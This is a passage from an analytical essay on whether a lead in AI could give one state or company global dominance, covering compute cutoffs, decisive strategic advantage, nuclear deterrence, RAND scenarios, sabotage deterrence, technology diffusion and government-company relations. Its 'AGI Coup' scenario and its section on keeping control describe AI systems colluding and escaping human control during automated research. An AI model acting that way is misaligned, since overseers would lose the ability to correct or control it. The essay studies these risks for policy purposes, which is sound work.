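where *p* is the chance of being cut off in a given year, *L* the loss that the alternative would prevent and *K* its yearly cost. With an invented 5 per cent chance of a $20 billion loss, it would be worth paying up to $1 billion a year. That is plenty for running open models at home and far too little for competing at the frontier. The GPS precedent is therefore likely to repeat itself only in part. Many countries will build a fallback, so cutting them off will hurt less, but few will build an equal. China is already paying for a full alternative, because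 it expects the restrictions to last and has a home market large enough to support one.

Europe could afford to build its own AI data centres. A one-gigawatt centre costs nearly $40 billion, and European Union members spend roughly ten times that on defence each year. Europe would still need chips from Nvidia and TSMC. But TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so if the American government cut Europe off from AI, it would risk Europe restricting access to those machines in return.

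## Decisive strategic advantage: from a lead to dominance

Export controls and cutting off accounts can at best keep a leader a few months ahead. To dominate, the leader must also turn that lead into power that nobody can resist, which is the fifth premise of the thesis. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, as one large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

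Under Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, no rival or alliance of rivals could refuse the leader's demands for long. Much of what people call AI dominance falls well short of that. Nvidia leads its market by a wide margin, but it can't compel governments. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and still lost the war. After the Cold War it was a hegemon, the strongest state in a system whose rules it largely wrote, yet Russia and China could refuse its demands.

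The advantage also depends on who the rivals are. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Several countries could already destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons, but none of them rules it. Domination is harder than destruction because the winner may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

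Believers in decisive advantage often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, but they also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed huge numbers of their enemies. The Aztecs and Incas had no warning and no time to copy Spanish weapons, whereas China and the United States have watched each other's AI for a decade and both have nuclear weapons.

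### How a short lead could become a large one

The argument for a decisive advantage from AI has four steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, which speeds up.
2. A lead of a few months then becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The gap gives the leader weapons or wealth that rivals can't answer.
4. The leader uses them before the rivals recover.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research that runs without people, as opposed to research in which AI assists them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that most frontier developers are planning for it, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month.

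Suppose a developer is *L* years ahead when its AI makes research *s* times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made

*s* × *L*

years of progress at the old pace. A six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up give 10 × 0.5, or five years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, five years is worth 70 points. The whole climb from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026 was 44.

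The leader is still only six months ahead in calendar time. If the follower automates its own research equally well, it will make the same five years of progress in the next six months, but by then the leader will have moved on again. The gap stays at five years of progress until the leader runs into limits and slows down. A six-month lead that seems harmless today could therefore matter a great deal later, even if it is still six months.

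### Chips, experiments and factories

The figure of five years assumes that AI speeds up every part of research. AI can think and write code faster, but researchers also have to wait for training runs, which take as long as the chips take. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. With a tenfold speed-up of the affected work, it gives:

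| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Progress in six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 5 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.6 years |
| 70% | 2.7 | 16 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 11 months |

If half of the work is waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can at most double the pace. If AI's help explains all of the American frontier's recent acceleration, from 14 to about 23 points a year, the overall speed-up so far is a factor of about 1.6, a little below the bottom row.

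More chips would shorten the wait, but the leader can't get them through intelligence alone, because they come from factories that take years to build. Automated researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. But a good automated researcher might learn more from each experiment or find smaller ones that answer the same question. Nobody knows how much this would help. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists as an open question whether a country with ten times its rival's compute could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. It also observes that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so whoever reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many first.

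Building weapons adds another delay. Suppose a new type of missile defence takes three years to build after it is designed, which would be quick. If a rival is six months behind and builds just as fast, the leader has the first version to itself for only six months, and the rival can use the three years of construction to notice the project, steal the plans or prepare a countermeasure. The leader could field better versions after that, but it would have to keep rebuilding its arsenal to benefit from them.

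Becoming rich enough to overwhelm everyone else would take longer still. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its economy grew by 30 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy ever has, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would need nearly five years to outproduce all other countries combined. A single company would have to grow far more. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

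Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, bases his case against decisive advantage on delays like these. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. He argues that no one will gain absolute power in a single moment, because scientists will have to validate discoveries and factories will have to make the goods. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a follower might steal the leader's model weights.

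The best reply is that progress can be gradual for the leader and still look like a jump to a rival six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments can't stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Some military advantages might also appear abruptly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps, which are moves that look attractive until their harm appears several decisions later. An AI that plans ten decisions ahead can set traps that an AI planning eight ahead will not see, so a small difference in compute could have a large effect.

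Mazarr is probably right about anything that needs factories. His argument is weaker for software, because a cyberweapon is ready as soon as someone has written and tested it. Cyberattack is therefore where a short lead is most likely to matter, and also where Chinese models were furthest behind in government tests. Yet a country that lost its power grid and banks to a cyberattack would still have its nuclear weapons, unless the attack disabled those too.

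### Submarines and the nuclear deterrent

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to hit back even after its enemy has struck first. This second-strike capability relies heavily on submarines, because they are hard to find and so hard to destroy. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all depend on them.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the point planners had expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to put the last of its twelve Columbia-class missile submarines into service around then and keep it until the 2080s. Before that submarine's first patrol, the science of finding submarines would already be about 50 years beyond what its designers had allowed for over its whole life.

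The idea has some physical basis. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and detectors made from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. Today's superconductors must be kept very cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but as of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

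The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and experts disagree widely about it. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, also a tenfold speed-up. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists whom the paper also quotes, warn that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and so keeps those theories in use. Undersea sensing would also face the delays described above, because somebody has to build the detectors and spread them across an ocean.

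Even if the detectors worked, an attacker would need nearly perfect results. Suppose a rival has *n* warheads and the attacker destroys or intercepts each with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is

*q*ⁿ

In 2025 outside analysts estimated that China had about 600 warheads. An attacker that could stop each one with 99 per cent reliability should still expect six to get through, and would have about a one in 400 chance of stopping them all. At 99.9 per cent reliability, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that at least one reached its target, and one warhead can destroy the centre of a large city.

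In practice, each warhead's chance of surviving an attack is not independent of the others'. China keeps some of its warheads in storage, and all the warheads on a submarine are lost if it is sunk. An attacker who could cut the rival's leaders off from their forces might prevent every launch at once. This is the most plausible way for AI to defeat a nuclear deterrent, but the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation and would learn whether it worked only by trying it. The rival could also respond to early signs of danger. Wildeford and Delaney expect nuclear powers to be able to harden their systems enough to keep a credible second strike. A frightened government might also prepare to launch its missiles at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely.

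Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the problem of retaliation by distinguishing a "strategic monopoly" on power from "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can win conflicts below the nuclear level while its rivals keep their deterrent. With subnuclear dominance, the leader could disable a rival's satellites, win a naval battle or dismantle a smaller country's defences, and its rival would have to choose between giving way and starting a nuclear war. But a nuclear power could still refuse any demand that threatened its survival. The leader would have great military superiority, and perhaps dominance over countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, but not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

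### Eight possible futures

Decisive advantage is only one of the outcomes that governments might have to prepare for. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads in AGI or several race closely, and in who gains power as a result.

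| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: America and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the inputs | *The New '90s*: Washington controls development and rivals fall years behind in using AGI |
| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: China reaches parity and both sides arm | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China exports its systems |
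| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small states all have it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together and escape human control |
| Development stops or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, on which both sides cheat | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears permanent inferiority and takes radical action, perhaps over Taiwan |

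The RAND researchers drafted scenarios from existing writing, tested them in 26 interviews, mainly with AI specialists, and revised them. They looked for the outcomes with the largest effects and did not estimate which were most likely, so the share of cells in which each side wins, a quarter, is not its probability of winning.

The scenarios are more useful for showing what has to go right for a country to win. *The New '90s* comes closest to the dominance thesis. It requires rivals to be more than a year behind in building AGI, the government to take charge, laboratories to prevent theft, and the AI to remain under control. The result is hegemony something like America's after the Cold War. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, China owes its success less to a better model than to using AGI widely at home and selling it abroad, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues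 say they don't know whether being first brings a geopolitical advantage, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

The argument in *Mushroom Cloud Computing* depends more on what governments believe about AGI than on what AGI can do. RAND saw a mild version of this in exercises in which participants advised the US government after a rival's apparent breakthrough. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

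### Would rivals let it happen?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that expected a rival to gain total power would sabotage the rival's AI project first. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A saboteur could begin with spying and covert interference that spoils training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Each side knows the other can do this, so neither makes a bid for dominance.

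Today's AI industry is vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a few broken links in the chip supply chain could delay a project for months or years. Their main red line, the activity that should trigger sabotage, is large-scale, fully automated AI research.

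Whether a lagging country would act depends on roughly four things. Let *p* be the chance that the leader will otherwise gain and use a decisive advantage, *D* the harm of being dominated, *e* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *W* the expected cost of the leader's retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

*e* × *p* × *D* > *W*

If *D* is 100 and *W* is 30, in invented units, and sabotage has an even chance of working, then a lagging country that thinks domination 80 per cent likely should act, because 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 is 40, which is more than *W*. If it thinks domination only 10 per cent likely, the result is 5, and it should not act. Pruet and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers. They argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, and much more if they arrive abruptly.

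Critics doubt that any government could estimate *p* or *e* well enough to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney ask how much progress China would tolerate before acting. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the theory's supporters admit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies two requirements: outsiders must be able to monitor the dangerous stage of progress, and stopping it must prevent smarter-than-human AI. One critic suggests that automated research might produce superintelligence within days, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

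The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. Mazarr contends that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader can threaten to retaliate, and cite a 2018 American policy that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage also loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces a country determined to race to spend time and money on protection, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond.

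These arguments suggest that covert sabotage is likely and stable deterrence doubtful. Spies and hackers need no new doctrine to interfere with a rival's data centres, and every delay they cause makes a decisive advantage harder to get. But the leader will improve its defences, possibly with the help of the AI it is protecting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China monitor each other's AI projects closely but promise not to attack them, stay roughly level, and protect their own infrastructure well enough that an attack would achieve little. By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that faster development could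 add to stability by bringing clarity.

### Keeping control of the AI

A leader can dominate through its AI only if the AI does what the leader wants. Automated research makes this harder to ensure. If AI does five years of research in six months, human supervisors have a tenth of the usual time to check each step, while AI is designing its own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a plausible way to lose control of superintelligence, and think even the leader's allies would have reason to fear it. If the leader lost control, being first would bring it no power, as in *The AGI Coup*.

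The best reply is that AI can also help with the checking. Some developers plan to have trusted models design and supervise more advanced ones, so that oversight speeds up along with research. This might work, but Pavel and colleagues note that errors could build up across generations and produce systems that are highly capable but unreliable. A leader could also use part of its lead for safety. With a six-month lead, it could stop for three months to test its models and still be three months ahead, though at ten times the normal pace of research, its gain would fall from five years of progress to two and a half. The leader has the most reason to skip the tests when a rival is close behind, which is also when it is least likely to gain a decisive advantage.

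Some RAND researchers therefore question whether being first should be the goal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. Another RAND paper suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could later overtake the winner if they better withstand the accidents and disruption that AI causes.

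## Diffusion: whether power goes to those who invent AI or those who use it

A country that loses the race to build advanced AI might still overtake the winner by using AI better. The dominance thesis depends on this being unlikely, since its sixth premise is that having the best AI matters more than using AI widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues the reverse in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Wellisz explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024) that Ding thinks nations rise by spreading a technology through many industries, and that dominating a few new industries matters much less.

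### Why slow adoption can beat fast invention

Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. They raise a country's productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them, so the payoff comes decades after the invention and goes mostly to the country that adapts fastest. Ding is arguing against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by being first into a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and keeping most of the profits.

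Electricity shows why adoption takes so long. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory to suit the work. Pruet and colleagues suggest that users of AI may still be at the stage of the one large motor.

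Let *L* be the inventor's lead, *T*₁ the time the inventor needs to spread the technology through half its economy, and *T*₂ the time its rival needs. The rival gets there first if

*L* + *T*₂ < *T*₁

A lead of a few months hardly matters when AI takes a decade or more to spread through half an economy. With hypothetical adoption times of 15 years for the United States and ten for China, China would reach that point almost four and a half years earlier, even if it started seven months behind, its average lag.

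In Ding's account, "skill infrastructure" speeds up adoption. This consists of the schools, courses and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to fit the technology to ordinary firms, which a handful of star scientists can't do.

### Britain, America, Germany and Japan

Ding's first case is Britain's rise between the late eighteenth century and the 1840s. Ding points to how widely British industry adopted machinery, and to the mechanics who installed it. Many of them learned at night lectures in mechanics' institutes, and trade associations connected them with scientists and businessmen. Leading-sector theory also explains Britain's rise, because Britain led in cotton.

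The two theories lead to different conclusions about the second case, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the best chemists and made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States overtook Britain in output per head and Germany did not. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

The third case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. According to Ding, as described in *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, this never happened because American employers used computers across the whole economy and had enough software engineers and computer scientists to do it.

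Ding chose these cases deliberately. The first two are the standard examples of leading-sector theory, so he challenges the theory where it should be strongest. Japan is a negative case, in which the theory predicted a new leading power that did not emerge. He also runs a statistical test on a larger group of countries, but it covers only the first half of his argument, that software skills help computers spread. The second half, that diffusion leads to national power, rests on three cases whose outcomes he knew in advance.

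*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, contains the main objections to it. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some warning from patents, by counting how many fields mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions make for good skill infrastructure, since without an answer we can only infer that a country had it after diffusion has happened. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify these institutions, but says they have kept the same function as their form changed from night lectures to computer science degrees.

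David Kang objects more simply that Japan had too few people to catch the United States, whereas China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of the American income per head to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its income per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its whole economy 71 per cent. But a country with half as many people and 85 per cent of the income per head has an economy only about 43 per cent as large, so the 71 per cent figure must reflect the very strong yen of those years. Kang's explanation therefore remains a rival to Ding's, and America's huge home market may have helped it against Germany as well. To become a great power, a country needs size as well as the productivity that diffusion brings.

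### Armies that buy AI and armies that change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that whether a force adopts an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the force must reorganise to use it. High costs restrict an innovation to rich states. A need for deep reorganisation favours newcomers, because established forces have more to give up.

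Adopting the aircraft carrier took both money and reorganisation. In 1918 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. But from that year until 1939 the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and it had other priorities. By 1941 Japan and the United States, which had started later, had better carrier aircraft than Britain and more practice in using them.

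Software is cheap to copy, so adopting AI should cost less than adopting carriers did, but it should require at least as much reorganisation. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". Usage figures are a poor measure of assimilation. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site offering commercial chatbots, to about three million soldiers and civilian staff. Two months later it reported more than a million users, but that count doesn't show whether any unit fights differently. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that American forces have also used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. China's armed forces publish no comparable usage figures. Segal describes a decade-old policy of "military-civil fusion" that speeds technology from Chinese companies to the army, but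 getting technology quickly doesn't ensure that the army uses it well.

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, makes the best-known argument that AI will not simply replace people in war. It starts from the economic principle that when the price of something falls, the things people use alongside it become more valuable. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, so it raises the value of good data and of judgment. According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, their account divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means working out which action best serves one's goals and values.

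Suppose a drone's software gives a probability *p* that a lorry is a missile launcher. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying a civilian lorry. The commander should fire if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At 95 per cent certainty, this means firing unless the harm is at least 19 times the benefit. Better software raises *p*, but someone still has to set *B* and *C*, and their values may change overnight if a ceasefire is near. The data can also become misleading, because an enemy that knows what the software looks for will disguise launchers as lorries.

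Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of supply and maintenance. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, an army may automate too soon. Their abstract (reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022) adds that armies using AI will become more complex, and their data and judgment will become targets for attack. They therefore expect friction and controversy rather than the rapid robotic wars and sudden shifts in power that others predict.

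One part of their argument is out of date. They treated AI as "a better, faster, and cheaper form of statistical prediction", in a passage that OODA Loop quotes, but today's models also write plans and carry them out, and can even estimate what a commander would want. The side with the better model may gain time, but its officers still have to decide whether to trust the model's estimates, and its government still has to decide what the war is for.

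### Who uses AI in 2026

The broadest comparison of countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company adjusts anonymised usage data from its own products for its share of devices, for internet access and for population. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) report the newest figures, for April to June.

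| Share of working-age people using AI | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

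The United States builds the best models but ranks only 21st in its rate of use, a gap between invention and use that Ding's theory allows for. The ranking also supports Kang's point about size, since the United States has roughly ten times as many users as the top-ranked Emirates.

China is not in Microsoft's top 25 for AI use, which puts the share of its people using AI below about 30 per cent in early 2026. That is probably an undercount, because many people in China use Chinese phone apps, on which Microsoft has little data. A Chinese state agency that surveys internet users counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. We therefore can't say with confidence whether AI use is more widespread in the United States or China.

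The share of people who use AI also doesn't show how deeply they use it. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs a team of agents. Surveys of companies come closer to measuring what Ding has in mind. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The figure was over 60 per cent in information and communication and far lower in construction. Even workers who are willing to use AI may find that their organisation isn't ready. Only 26 per cent of AI users worldwide told Microsoft that their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026).

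### Services in America, factories in China

Ding expects the United States to do better than China at diffusion. He sees China as strong in research spending, papers and patents but weaker in software engineering and in getting companies to adopt new technology. In his reply to the roundtable, he faults American policymakers for concentrating on stopping leaks to China rather than on training engineers and welcoming Chinese students.

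Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, expects the United States and China to lead in different areas of AI, an outcome he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity and thinks more likely than a decisive victory for either. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides the competition into the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards other countries use, and the building of AI into physical things such as robots, vehicles and weapons. An advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to another. American firms could keep the lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world and put AI into machines and factories.

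The evidence for China's half of the forecast is uneven. Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, but it is unclear how much power this gives Beijing. A Brazilian firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model becomes more productive, pays the developer little or nothing and can't be cut off. By Ding's logic, Brazil gains the most. China's gain is less direct. Engineers who get used to its models may later buy its chips and cloud services, and Chinese companies may end up setting the standards.

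China has the better starting position in manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined and over eight times as many as the United States. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and involve little AI, but they give China the machines, engineers and production data to which AI could be added. Its government also treats diffusion as a goal in itself. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though officials under pressure to meet these targets may count a lot of shallow use.

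Kahl thought that selling H200 chips to China would make the split more likely. Washington has since tightened other limits on China's compute, but this weakens his forecast only if a compute shortage also holds back Chinese factories. The factories may be able to cope with a shortage, because a robot that runs a small model on its own chip needs little data-centre compute.

Segal reports that the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union also hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. He is unsure whether their wider hope of AI independence is "more than a pipe dream", because AI that improves itself could leave them too far behind to ever catch up.

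### If AI does the work of adoption

Every general-purpose technology so far has needed people to install it. People had to redesign factories for the dynamo, for example, but an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and redesign the workflow. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so fast that its own replication drives its diffusion.

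Adoption would then take much less time, and the inequality above could reverse. Suppose AI makes adoption ten times faster in both countries, so that the United States needs 18 months and China 12. China starts seven months later, so it finishes after 19 months, one month behind the United States, even though it is still much better at adoption. Ding's theory depends on adoption being slow compared with the inventor's lead, and the history he draws on contains no case where adoption was fast.

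Users would also depend on the inventor's compute, though they never depended on its other resources in this way. A country with few engineers could rent AI engineers, but these need chips for every hour they work. The scarce input would shift from skills, which any country can teach, to data centres, most of which are American. A developer could also keep its best model for its own use, which Edison could hardly have done with electricity.

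Early signs suggest that AI spreads faster as models improve. Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better. On one standard test of knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50 per cent with GPT-3.5 to about 80 per cent with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. The share of people using AI in early 2026 was 43 per cent higher in South Korea and 34 per cent higher in Japan than in the first half of 2025. The improvement in the models did not depend on either government training people, although Microsoft also credits national policies in Japan.

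AI has spread furthest in software development. On GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Yet the number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was still about 4 per cent higher than a year before. Microsoft's explanation is that customers want more software when it is cheaper. If so, AI is increasing how much skilled people produce and has not yet made them unnecessary, which fits Ding's argument. But AI spreads most easily in software, because the work is already digital, programs can test the results and the users are programmers.

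A hospital or a steelworks would be a better test of AI diffusion. AI can't give itself access to patient records, change the law on liability or persuade a manager to give up a department. Agents can help plan a power grid, but people still have to build it. According to figures Microsoft uses, about a third of people in the Global South have no internet access and a tenth have no electricity.

If invention and use were converging, four changes should be visible. The delay between a model's release and a measurable rise in productivity would shrink from years to months. Firms with few engineers would gain as much as firms with many, so skills would no longer predict who benefits. New companies staffed mainly by AI would take customers from established ones that were slow to reorganise, as happened to some factories built for steam. Countries with early access to the best models would also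 pull away from equally skilled countries that had to wait. A permanent restriction on foreign access would test this last prediction. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 lasted only 19 days, which was too short to show up in economic statistics.

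## Companies and states: who commands the power

Private companies own most of the models and data centres behind AI. So whether power comes from inventing AI or from using it, the dominance thesis needs its seventh premise, that states command what their firms hold. Governments had less reason to doubt this with earlier technologies. Segal points out that public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas the US government spent only about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investors put more than 80 times as much into American AI companies in 2025.

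A government can stand in five relations to an AI company, often several at once:

| Relation | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It owns the firm | Appoint managers and set goals | The US government owned the factories behind the first atomic bombs |
| It commands the firm | Order it to act or to stop | In February 1942 Washington halted the production of civilian cars |
| It buys from the firm | Bargain over terms or go elsewhere | The Pentagon buys chatbots for its staff |
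| It regulates the firm | Set rules, grant licences and punish breaches | Nvidia needs licences to sell advanced chips to China |
| It depends on the firm | Persuade it or find a replacement | Ukraine's army communicates through SpaceX's Starlink satellites |

### Bremmer's thesis

In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued that the biggest technology companies had become geopolitical powers. Segal quotes his claim that they "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Sovereignty usually means final authority over a territory. Bremmer meant that online, the companies write the rules, decide who may enter and throw people out. Facebook and Twitter, for example, had barred a sitting US president in January 2021. Segal adds that AI companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state in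 a tax dispute.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, applies a similar argument to AI. She notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP, but the comparison is misleading because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP measures one year's output. Her better evidence is that companies now do work that intelligence agencies used to do. For example, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target American warships.

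The usual reply is that states still make the law, command armed force and control territory. A data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and its owners live under some state's jurisdiction. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024. That same month, a Brazilian judge blocked Elon Musk's social network X, which came back more than five weeks later after complying with the court's orders. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its best models offline worldwide.

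Bremmer's thesis fits small countries best, since they have little to threaten a foreign company with. A company's power against its own government depends mostly on how hard the company is to replace.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The hardest test so far of whether companies or states command AI began with an ordinary sale. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

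Anthropic's terms had always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him. American agencies can already buy location data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine it with other records into a profile of almost anyone.

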